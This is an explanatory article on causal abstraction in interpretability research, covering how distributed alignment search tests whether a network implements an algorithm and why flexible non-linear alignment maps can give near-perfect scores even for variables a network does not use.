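# How flexible alignment maps can report causal variables that a neural network does not use

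## How an alignment map is trained and tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication from input to output, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that this level of detail gives people no understanding of the principles behind the network's behaviour. Researchers would like a much shorter description, such as an algorithm with two or three named steps, and evidence that the network really goes through those steps.

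Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small algorithm correctly describes a large network. Roughly, the two have to respond to interventions in the same way. If an intermediate step of the algorithm is changed, and the matching change is made inside the network, both should produce the same output. The hard part is deciding which part of the network corresponds to which step. In much recent work, a trained function called the alignment map specifies this correspondence. If the map is flexible enough, it can pass the test on a network that does not use the step.

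### One swap, in an algorithm and in a network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, **h** (in a language model, each layer produces one for each position in the text). Each number is the activation of one neuron.

The algorithm being aligned with the network is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of earlier variables. Inputs come first and the output comes last. The dispute is only about the intermediate variables. An intervention on the model overrides one variable's rule, holds that variable at a chosen value, and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

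The standard exercise is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the right output is

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

so the output is true if both pairs match or neither does. AABB and ABCD are true, ABCC is false. The obvious algorithm computes the left equality, computes the right equality, and compares them. There are others. One computes only the left equality as a separate step and does the rest in one go, and another just copies the first object and leaves all the work to the end. All of them are correct on every input, so no amount of watching a network's answers will tell them apart.

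An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces the value of one variable with the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose the base is AABC and the source is ABCC. On AABC, the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the output is false. On ABCC, the left equality is false and the right one is true, so the output is also false. When the algorithm runs on AABC with the left equality's value taken from ABCC, both equalities are false, so they agree and the output is true.

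The pair is useful because both runs output false without the swap. The output would still be false if the swap did nothing or if it only carried over the source's final answer.

Researchers then perform the same intervention on the network. They run it on both inputs and record the two hidden states at some layer. They replace the part of the base state that supposedly holds the left equality with the same part of the source state, then run the remaining layers. The algorithm predicts that the output will be true.

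Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to do this by hand. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, with the values max(0, x₁−x₂), max(0, x₂−x₁), max(0, x₃−x₄) and max(0, x₄−x₃). The first two are both zero exactly when the left pair match. Later layers recover the two gaps |x₁−x₂| and |x₃−x₄|, take the absolute difference between them, and subtract 0.99 times their sum. Zero or less means true. Write A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2:

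| Run | Hidden state | Final value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base AABC | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | false |
| Source ABCC | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | false |
| Base with the first two neurons from the source | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | true |

In this network the first two neurons hold the left equality and the last two hold the right one. That is the situation which the strictest notion, constructive abstraction, describes. It requires a separate group of neurons for each variable (leftover neurons can go unassigned) and a rule for reading the variable's value off its group. It also requires that the order of operations makes no difference. One can intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm:

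$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here *i* is an intervention on the network *N*, τ translates network states into states of the algorithm *A*, and ω translates interventions. In practice, people check a weaker version, using only interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs.

### Changing the coordinates

Networks that come out of training are rarely this tidy. A single neuron usually takes part in encoding several things, and one variable is spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the trouble with a network for logical "and". It has two inputs, *p* and *q*, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and two neurons:

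$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The output is true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This rule works on all four inputs, since the sum exceeds 1.8 only when *p* = *q* = 1, where it is 1.88.

Suppose the first neuron holds *p*. The base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1, with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is *p* = *q* = 1, with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). If the source's *p* replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs true. If the source's first neuron value replaces the base's, the network gets 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs false. The network therefore does not implement "and" over *p* and *q* when these variables are matched to individual neurons.

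But the two neurons are only the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden state back recovers *p* and *q* as its coordinates. Swapping the first of these coordinates and rotating forward again gives the state (0.60, 1.28), for which the output is true. The network was the same in both tests, so the first result was an artefact of the coordinates used.

An alignment map φ generalises this move. It is an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates, and the experimenter assigns some set *S* of those coordinates to a variable. The intervention becomes

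$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the coordinates in } S \text{ taken from } \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})\,\big)$$

and the network continues from **h**′. Invertibility is there for two reasons. The network's later layers need an ordinary hidden state to work on, so there has to be a way back. And if the experimenter swaps nothing, φ⁻¹ returns exactly the state that φ received, so the map on its own cannot alter the network's behaviour. It acts only through the swap.

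### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a hidden state with hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds one by gradient descent:

1. Train a network on the task, or take one that somebody has already trained, and freeze its weights. They stay fixed from here on.
2. Pick an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will get.
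3. Draw a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base with the source's value put in, and write down the output *y*. This is the label.
4. Run the network on both inputs, make the swap through the current φ, and let the later layers produce a probability for each possible output.
5. Change φ slightly so that *y* becomes more probable. Repeat with new pairs.

The quantity that step 5 reduces is the cross-entropy loss

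$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{n} \log p_N\big(y_n \mid \mathbf{h}'_n\big)$$

which is large whenever the network gives the predicted output a low probability. The gradient has to travel back through the frozen later layers to reach φ, so the map gets detailed information about how those layers react to every possible nudge.

The algorithm determines the label. For the pair AABC and ABCC, the label is "true", even though the network outputs "true" for neither input without intervention. Training then searches for a set of coordinates that makes the network's output match the label.

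The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's most probable output matches the algorithm's prediction. A perfect map scores 1.00, and guessing on a balanced true-or-false task scores 0.50.

On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 such training examples for each algorithm, and the search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. In a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates for each equality, the two-equalities algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first hidden layer, 0.57 at the second and 0.50 at the third. The best result from a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons was 0.60. The algorithm that copies the first object did not exceed 0.55 at any layer. These figures are the best of three runs, on the training pairs. With rotations, then, the method did distinguish between the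 two algorithms and between layers.

In the worked example, a high IIA for "left equality" is compatible with a network that has not yet compared anything. The swapped coordinates might hold the objects A and B themselves rather than a judgement about whether they are equal. Moving them into the base would then turn AABC into ABBC, for which the right output is also true. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second map inside the first to look for the identity of the first object among the left-equality coordinates. It scored about 0.51, no better than guessing, and they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

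Their other experiment used BERT, a language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word. The variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". IIA was again 1.00, but this time the second map split the supposed entailment coordinates into separate records of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. They called the result a "data structure" containing two word identities. So even in the paper that introduced the method, the first description of what the coordinates held was wrong despite a perfect score, and it took a further experiment to notice.

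In step 2, the researcher chooses the number of coordinates in advance. Boundless DAS, a later extension of the method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number along with the rotation, using soft boundaries that gradually harden during training.

The usual test case on language models is indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) pairs this task with an algorithm that has a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. In the pattern ABBA, as in this example, the second person named is the giver, and the output is the first name. In ABAB, the first person is the giver, and the output is the second name. Under this algorithm, swapping in the order variable from an ABAB source text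 about two other people should change the continuation from "Juana" to "Kristi", without carrying over the names in the source.

### What each kind of map takes for granted

DAS needs φ to be invertible and differentiable. Many families of functions meet these conditions, and choosing one is in effect a guess about how networks store information.

| Alignment map | Form | Assumption about encoding |
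|---|---|---|
| Identity | φ(h) = h | Each variable has neurons of its own |
| Rotation | φ(h) = Qh, with Q orthogonal | Each variable has a flat subspace, at right angles to those of other variables |
| Invertible linear | φ(h) = Wh, with W any invertible matrix | Each variable has a flat subspace, at any angle to the others |
| Reversible neural network | Many invertible non-linear layers | A variable may lie along any curved surface |

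The first assumption is called the privileged bases hypothesis. The identity map needs no training, so the search is only over which neurons to pick.

Rotations and general linear maps both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts in directions, or in flat subspaces, of the hidden state. They differ in a way that is easy to miss. For a single swapped coordinate, any linear map amounts to

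$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where **w** is the row of the matrix that reads the coordinate and **v** is the column of the inverse matrix that writes it back. In a rotation **w** and **v** are the same vector. The map measures the difference between source and base along one direction and pushes the base state along that same direction. In a general invertible matrix they can be different vectors, provided that **w**·**v** = 1. The map can then measure along one direction and push along a partly different one. Geiger and colleagues insisted on orthogonal matrices in order to keep to rotation and exclude scaling. *Model Alignment Search*, a method for exchanging variables between two separately trained networks, uses the wider class.

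The alignment map can also be a reversible neural network, which is nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues use a RevNet, a residual network whose layers are all invertible. They can make it more flexible by adding or widening layers.

The linear representation hypothesis says that neural networks encode variables as directions in their activations. A decent argument for it is that a later layer can easily read whatever lies along a direction. Researchers have also found many variables encoded this way, in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, although all of those studies used linear tools. However, small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, where no linear map can isolate it. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and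 colleagues that same year considered several studies of non-linearly encoded concepts strong evidence against the hypothesis.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map φ to be linear, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that a general theory should not impose that restriction. But if any map is allowed, the test becomes uninformative, because for any algorithm and any network, some map will fit the one to the other. Researchers disagree about which families of maps to allow.

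### Carrying a variable and using it

A network *carries* a variable at some layer if the hidden state there contains information about the variable's value. It *uses* the variable if it also draws on that information to produce its output when it runs on an ordinary input without intervention.

A network can easily carry a variable without using it. For example, we could add a fifth neuron to the hand-made equality network that is 1 when the left pair match and 0 otherwise, and give it no outgoing connections. The neuron would carry the left equality perfectly, but the output would never depend on it. Before interventions became common, the usual tool was the probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from the hidden state. A probe would score 100 percent on the fifth neuron. Successful probing therefore shows that a network carries a variable, but not whether the variable has any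 causal role.

An interchange intervention on the fifth neuron alone changes nothing downstream, so the output for the base AABC stays false where the algorithm predicts true, and the neuron correctly fails the test. The method was attractive because it could reject such neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the property wrong. A swap seems to test all three. Putting the left equality of ABCC into the run on AABC forces the network to treat the two As as different. If the output then goes wrong in the way this mistake would produce, the network seems to have been relying on the swapped coordinates.

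The argument for trusting a high IIA also relies on the network's weights being frozen, so the swap can affect the output only through layers that the network already had. The agreement must also hold over thousands of pairs, many of them like AABC and ABCC, where neither input's own answer is the right one. Many researchers have found this evidence sufficient. Stanford NLP's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, a tutorial for the method, states, "If we can find such rotation, we claim there is an alignment".

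*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) still interprets IIA this way, stating that high IIA "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". Trinley and colleagues use Boundless DAS to study how language models choose a pronoun for somebody mentioned earlier. They test three mechanisms in six models: retrieving the pronoun that the text gave the person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and falling back on the stereotype for the person's occupation. Their search over layers found every mechanism somewhere in every model, with IIA between 0.60 and 1.00. In Gemma-2-9B, retrieval and recency both scored 1.00 at the same layer. Trinley and colleagues note that two mechanisms can both score well simply because they often predict the same pronoun. On data sets they designed to separate the mechanisms, recency stayed distinct while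 the other two largely overlapped.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Parasite Features* that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when φ is linear.

The argument for sufficiency is weak because frozen weights do not establish use. They guarantee that the network had the machinery to turn **h**′ into the predicted output, but the network may never apply that machinery to that information in an ordinary run. The fifth neuron failed because the experiment swapped it by itself, in fixed coordinates. When φ is trained, the coordinates are learned, and they may mix that neuron with others that do affect the output. The loss depends only on how probable the predicted output is after a swap, so gradient descent keeps adjusting φ as long as that probability rises, whatever those coordinates do without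 a swap.

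## A proof that any algorithm fits any network

How good can the fit become if φ may be any invertible function at all? Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can be perfect. Take any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves the same task. Under five assumptions, there is an alignment map with which every interchange intervention gives exactly the output that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are these:

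- The inputs are countable. Somebody could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
- Every layer is injective, which means that two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output there is some hidden state from which the later layers make that output the single most probable one. No input has to produce this state.
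- The orderings match. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

None of them requires the network to compute the algorithm's intermediate variables, or anything like them.

### A perfect map for a variable the network never computes

The two-neuron network for logical "and" from the previous section illustrates how this works. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the sum h₁ + h₂ is 1.28x₁ + 0.60x₂, and the network only compares it with the threshold of 1.8.

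Suppose an algorithm computes x₁ AND x₂ indirectly. It first computes v = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Then it outputs (NOT v) AND x₁. This is correct on all four inputs because the output is 1 only when the inputs are the same and x₁ is 1, which means both are 1. But the network never computes whether its inputs differ.

To align the two anyway, let φ rewrite each hidden state as a code (v, x), where x is the whole input, which can be numbered from 0 to 3 to serve as a coordinate. The four inputs get the codes (0,00), (1,01), (1,10) and (0,11). A swap takes v from the source and keeps x from the base. If both inputs have the same v, the code doesn't change, and the network gives its usual, correct answer. If they have different values of v, the swap creates a code that no input has. The four such codes are (1,00), (0,01), (0,10) and (1,11), for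 which the algorithm outputs 0, 0, 1 and 0, respectively.

The inverse map has to turn each of these four codes into a hidden state. No ordinary run puts any restriction on the choice. The map needs three unvisited states from which the network outputs 0 and one from which it outputs 1, and there are plenty of both:

| Code (v, x) | Origin | Hidden state | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
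| (0,00) | input 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,01) | input 01 | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (1,10) | input 10 | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | 0 |
| (0,11) | input 11 | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | 1 |
| (1,00) | swap only | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| (0,01) | swap only | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0 |
| (0,10) | swap only | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| (1,11) | swap only | (−3, −3) | −6 | 0 |

If the base is 10 and the source is 11, the base has the code (1,10) and the source has v = 0, so the swap gives (0,10). The inverse map sends this to (2, 2), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all sixteen pairs of base and source, so IIA is 1.00. A researcher who saw only this score would conclude that the network computes XOR.

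The proof uses the network's weights only to check which side of the threshold each chosen point lies on. It would work for any other network that computes "and", whatever its method, and only the hidden states in the table would change. Similarly, v could have been any other function of the two inputs instead of XOR.

### The general construction

The general proof does the same thing with infinitely many inputs. It works through the network layer by layer and assigns each variable one coordinate in one layer. In layers without variables, φ leaves the hidden state unchanged.

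At a layer that does have variables, each interchange intervention depends only on the choice of inputs for the base run and for the source of each swapped variable (a source may itself come from a run with earlier swaps). If the inputs are countable, meaning that they can be numbered in a list, then so are the interventions and the hidden states they produce. But a layer of real-valued neurons has uncountably many possible states, so almost all of them never occur.

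Next, Sutter and colleagues assign a code to each state that occurs, chosen so that every coordinate takes a different value for every state. This is possible because the real line only has to supply countably many labels. The coordinate assigned to v then holds a number that identifies the entire hidden state, and therefore the entire input, whereas in the toy case it held only v. A separate decoding rule looks up the value of v for that input. The leftover coordinates identify the base in the same way.

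A swap then produces a mixed code, with the source's label in one place and the base's labels in the others. These labels determine the algorithm's output under the intervention, y. By the reachability assumption, there is a hidden state from which the network outputs y. Because the network is continuous, a small enough change to that state cannot raise any other output above y, so the network still outputs y throughout a small ball around it. The ball contains uncountably many points, so uncountably many remain after excluding the countably many states that ordinary runs visit. The inverse map sends each mixed code to a different one of these remaining points, and Sutter and colleagues then extend φ to the rest of the space while keeping it invertible.

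If the algorithm has further variables in later layers, the leftover coordinates carry the earlier values forward and the procedure repeats. The proof never uses any fact about how the network gets from a hidden state to an output. In effect, the inverse map runs the algorithm and then picks a hidden state that makes the network output the answer.

### How often the assumptions hold

Text meets the countability assumption because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and digital images meet it too. The equality networks that Sutter and colleagues trained take real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them. On a computer, finite precision makes any set of inputs countable, but it also makes the number of hidden states finite, so the argument about uncountable balls no longer applies as it stands. A map then needs enough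 spare states, which is not a problem because sixteen neurons stored in 32 bits each have up to 2⁵¹² joint states and an experiment has perhaps a million pairs.

The requirement that the orderings match is mild for algorithms with two or three steps, but it would rule out fitting an algorithm with a hundred sequential steps to a network with twelve layers.

Reachability can fail in language models because of the softmax bottleneck. A model with far fewer dimensions than vocabulary items may be unable to make some tokens the most probable, whatever the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this is possible in theory but rare in practice. On many tasks, every output is the right answer to some input. A network that solves such a task meets the reachability assumption, leaving aside exact ties, because those inputs already produce suitable states in each layer.

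Injectivity matters more because it guarantees that every layer has enough information to compute every variable. If no two inputs produce the same hidden state at a layer, that state identifies the input, and a complicated enough function can recover from it anything the input determines.

It fails for the hand-made equality network from the previous section. That network's first layer keeps only the gaps within each pair, so AABC and BBBC produce the same hidden state. No map at that layer can align the network with the algorithm that copies the first object. Suppose the source begins with A. Copying this A into AABC changes nothing, and the algorithm outputs false. Copying it into BBBC gives ABBC, for which the algorithm outputs true. The swap uses the same hidden states in both cases, so the network must give the same output, which is wrong for one of them.

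Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is injective with probability one when its initial weights are random and the states of all positions in a layer are taken together. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to trained transformers and to the state at the last position alone.

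In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the two final states as a function of the network's weights. If all the components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is this function. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues exhibit weights for which the two final states differ, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights give different final states with probability one. With a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves the result for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, because such a step cannot flatten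 a region of weights with volume into a set of measure zero.

This also covers the earlier layers. If two prompts had the same complete state at some layer, all later computation would be the same, so they would have the same final state.

Consistent with this, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in any model or layer after comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in each search. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-position states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error.

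Two tokens with identical embeddings will still collide, and the proof does not cover ReLU, the max(0, ·) function in the equality network, because ReLU has a kink. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to output probabilities, with the caveat that real models use finite-precision numbers. This caveat matters when only the last position is considered. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per position, and at 16 bits each they allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. There are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last-position state. This limit does not apply to the joint state of all positions, which is what Theorem 1 needs, because the joint state grows with the prompt.

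The proof has a smaller gap for algorithms with variables in several layers. There, it also relies on later layers keeping the artificial states from earlier swaps distinct, but Nikolaou and colleagues' result covers only states that real prompts produce. The gap does not arise when all the variables are in one layer, as in the usual experiments.

The remaining assumption is competence, which means that the network's answers always match the algorithm's. The theorem needs it because the map has no effect without a swap. Taken literally, the assumption fails for most language models on most tasks, since it allows no mistakes.

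### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is an existence proof. Its map is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of inputs, and building it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The map need not be continuous, while DAS can only search among differentiable maps. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will find such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a reversible network of practical size can express it.

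It also gives no reason to expect that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. In the toy case, the entry for (0,10) has to be a state on the far side of the threshold. Someone who knew the other seven rows of the table, but not the algorithm, could not work this out.

The theorem also has no consequences for rotations or other linear maps, all of which fail in the toy case. Going from base 11 to source 01 changes x₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves x₂ alone, and so does going from base 10 to source 00. The hidden states therefore differ by the same vector in both pairs, so a linear map must shift both bases by the same amount. For base 11, the source has v = 1 and the algorithm predicts 0, so the shift must lower the sum from 1.88 to 1.8 or less. For base 10, the source has v = 0 and the algorithm predicts 1, so the same shift would have to raise the sum from 1.28 to above 1.8, which is impossible.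 Linear maps can mislead people in other ways, but showing that takes other arguments.

The theorem assumes a competent network, so it cannot explain the near-perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues also obtained on untrained language models, which are separate evidence. Still, the proof's construction suggests why such scores are possible. Every coordinate of its codes identifies the state it came from, so a swap between any two different inputs produces a mixed code, and the map can be built to give each mixed code any output. The network's own answers matter only when there is no swap or when base and source are the same. An untrained network might therefore pass every swap between different inputs, provided that some hidden state leads to each output. Whether training a map achieves this is an empirical question.

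### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers made a version of this argument decades earlier. Many held that having a mind means carrying out the right computation, which raises the question of when a physical object carries out a computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

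Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before arguing against it. The example follows a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, divided into seven one-minute stages. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. The automaton to be matched alternates between two states, A and B. "A" is defined as any physical state that the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" as any that it is in during the other three. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. Other labels would give any other sequence.

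In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address, Searle (2002) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He thought that people assign computations to physical objects rather than discover them there. But he granted that a stricter definition of computation, with conditions on the causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the conclusion about the wall.

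Chalmers tried to supply such conditions. An automaton's rule covers what would have happened in other circumstances, while Putnam's labels record only what happened on one run. The labels don't guarantee that A would still have led to B if something had disturbed the rock at 12:03.

Chalmers went on to show that this objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a system keeps a record of all its inputs and also has a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. The record puts the system into a different physical state for every sequence of inputs. One can then label each physical state with the state the automaton would have reached after that sequence, and use the dial's other settings for automaton states that never come up. These labels are right for all possible inputs, so the system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a machine that always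 outputs zero, once it has a record and a dial, also implements a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers found this "quite counterintuitive".

Theorem 1 is very close to this result. Injectivity plays the same role as the record of inputs, and in both cases the system must already give the right answers. Putnam had seen that this would collapse functionalism, the view that internal organisation is what matters for minds, into behaviourism, the view that only behaviour matters. Similarly, an unrestricted alignment test cannot distinguish between two neural networks that solve the same task, however differently they work inside.

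Chalmers responded by requiring more structure. In a combinatorial state automaton, the state is a list of separate components, each with its own rule for how it depends on the others. To implement one, an object needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, conditions that few rocks meet. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is constructive abstraction, which assigns separate neurons to each variable.

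The construction in Theorem 1 meets most of this requirement. Each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinate, and a researcher can swap each coordinate independently and get the predicted output. The only unmet part is the separate physical regions, because φ computes every coordinate from the whole layer. Chalmers required these regions, though he briefly mentioned alternatives. Interpretability researchers stopped requiring them when they began to rotate hidden states, and the theorem shows that without some other restriction, any algorithm fits any network.

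Geiger and colleagues, who connected the theorem with this debate, regard it as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. Putnam only relabelled what the rock was already doing, whereas φ comes with interventions that make the network's output follow the algorithm. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened otherwise, but the argument from Theorem 1 holds whichever of them is right, because its map also gets the counterfactual swaps right.

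According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, the philosophers who replied to Putnam and Searle generally accepted that an unrestricted mapping is fatal, and added constraints on what counts as an implementation. These constraints may still not single out one computation. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) argued that theories with such constraints are compatible with a weaker form of the result, and Shagrir has also examined whether any of them can stop one system from implementing several different complex automata at once. Geiger and colleagues instead count the gerrymandered maps as implementations, but deny that every implementation explains what a network does.

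## Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

The existence theorem does not show whether gradient descent can find such a map in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this by repeating the original DAS experiments with more flexible maps, using both trained networks and networks with random weights. A network with random weights could implement any of the algorithms in question only by chance.

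### Hierarchical equality with three kinds of map

Their equality network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each of the four objects is a list of four random numbers, and the trained network gets over 99 percent of inputs right. The three candidate algorithms come from the original experiment. One computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality, and one copies the first object.

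At each layer they tried identity maps, rotation maps (which they call linear) and RevNets, and gave each variable 1, 2 or 8 coordinates. A RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, *a* and *b*, and changes each half by adding a function of the other:

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

Here *F* and *G* are small neural networks whose width is the map's hidden size. Subtracting G(a′) from *b*′ gives *b*, and subtracting F(b) from *a*′ then gives *a*, so the layer is invertible however complicated *F* and *G* are. The main experiment used ten such layers with a hidden size of 16.

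Each map was trained on 1.28 million swaps and scored on 10,000 held-out swaps. The headline figures are the best of ten runs.

Identity maps generally did worst. Rotation maps reproduced the original pattern, in which IIA for both equality algorithms falls sharply by the third layer. IIA stayed close to 1.00 at every layer with RevNets.

The structure of the network accounts for the difference. As Sutter and colleagues define it, only one matrix and a softmax follow the third layer, so the output is true when a weighted sum of the 16 activations is above a threshold. After a swap with a rotation map, that sum is one number that depends on the base plus another that depends on the source:

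$$\text{score} = f(\text{base}) + g(\text{source})$$

Four swaps are possible with two bases, only one of which has a matching right pair, and two sources, only one of which has a matching left pair. The algorithm predicts "true" when both pairs in a swap match or neither does, and "false" for the other two swaps. The scores of the two "true" swaps add up to the same total as the scores of the two "false" swaps, since each total contains both values of *f* and both values of *g*. The "true" swaps therefore cannot both score above the threshold while the "false" swaps both score below it. At least one of the four swaps must give the wrong result, so if the four cases are equally common, no rotation map or other linear map can score above 0.75 at this layer.

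A RevNet does not have this limit because its inverse can combine the base's coordinates with the source's non-linearly before the network processes the result. At the third layer the inverse must do this, because the readout cannot compare two equalities. So when a RevNet scores near 1.00 there, the alignment map itself is making the comparison. The trained network made its own comparison earlier, and the map makes another one for the swapped values.

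When a one-layer RevNet was used on the first layer of the trained network, IIA rose with the RevNet's hidden size and with the number of swapped coordinates. The theorem's construction encodes the whole input in one coordinate. A small RevNet cannot do this, so its IIA is higher when more coordinates are swapped.

Sutter and colleagues then measured IIA at the first layer throughout the network's training. Before training, the largest RevNet reached an IIA of more than 0.80 for the two-equalities algorithm. The IIA of simpler maps rose gradually to a similar level as the network learned. In untrained networks, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones, perhaps because fewer random layers separate the map from the output.

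### The algorithm that would not fit

No map succeeded with the algorithm that copies the first object. IIA stayed around 0.50 for identity maps, rotations and RevNets, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

The trained network seems to keep the information about the first object, but in a form that is hard to extract. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network, ten times over, and never found two with the same hidden state, so they saw no sign that injectivity fails, as it would if the network had discarded the object. At the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same two equality values were only about 0.0003 apart, while pairs with different equality values came no closer than about 0.015. The network appears to give similar hidden states to inputs whose differences don't matter for its task, much as the hand-made equality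 network gives AABC and BBBC the same hidden state.

They also found that IIA did not exceed 0.55 even on the map's own 1.28 million training swaps, so the map was not merely failing to generalise. When they cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the same kind of RevNet scored over 0.99 on them. It could memorise a thousand cases but had too little capacity for the function that the full set required.

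This makes the failure poor evidence that the test can still reject wrong algorithms. The failure mainly reflects the limited size of the map, and a larger RevNet might succeed. The algorithm also fitted somewhat better during the first half of the network's training, especially at the third layer, before the effect faded.

### Networks with a known algorithm

We can't be certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses, so another experiment in the same paper trains networks to use a particular one. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. The And-Or-And algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then returns true if either check succeeds. The And-Or algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then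 returns true if both checks succeed.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow each algorithm under interventions on fixed groups of neurons in its second layer. They then froze the weights and looked for both algorithms at that layer:

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or rotation | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
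| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or | Identity or rotation | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Identity and rotation maps picked out the right algorithm both times, but RevNets fitted the wrong one about as well as the right one. This result is more informative than the scores on untrained networks because researchers face the same situation, with a competent network and two plausible accounts of how it works.

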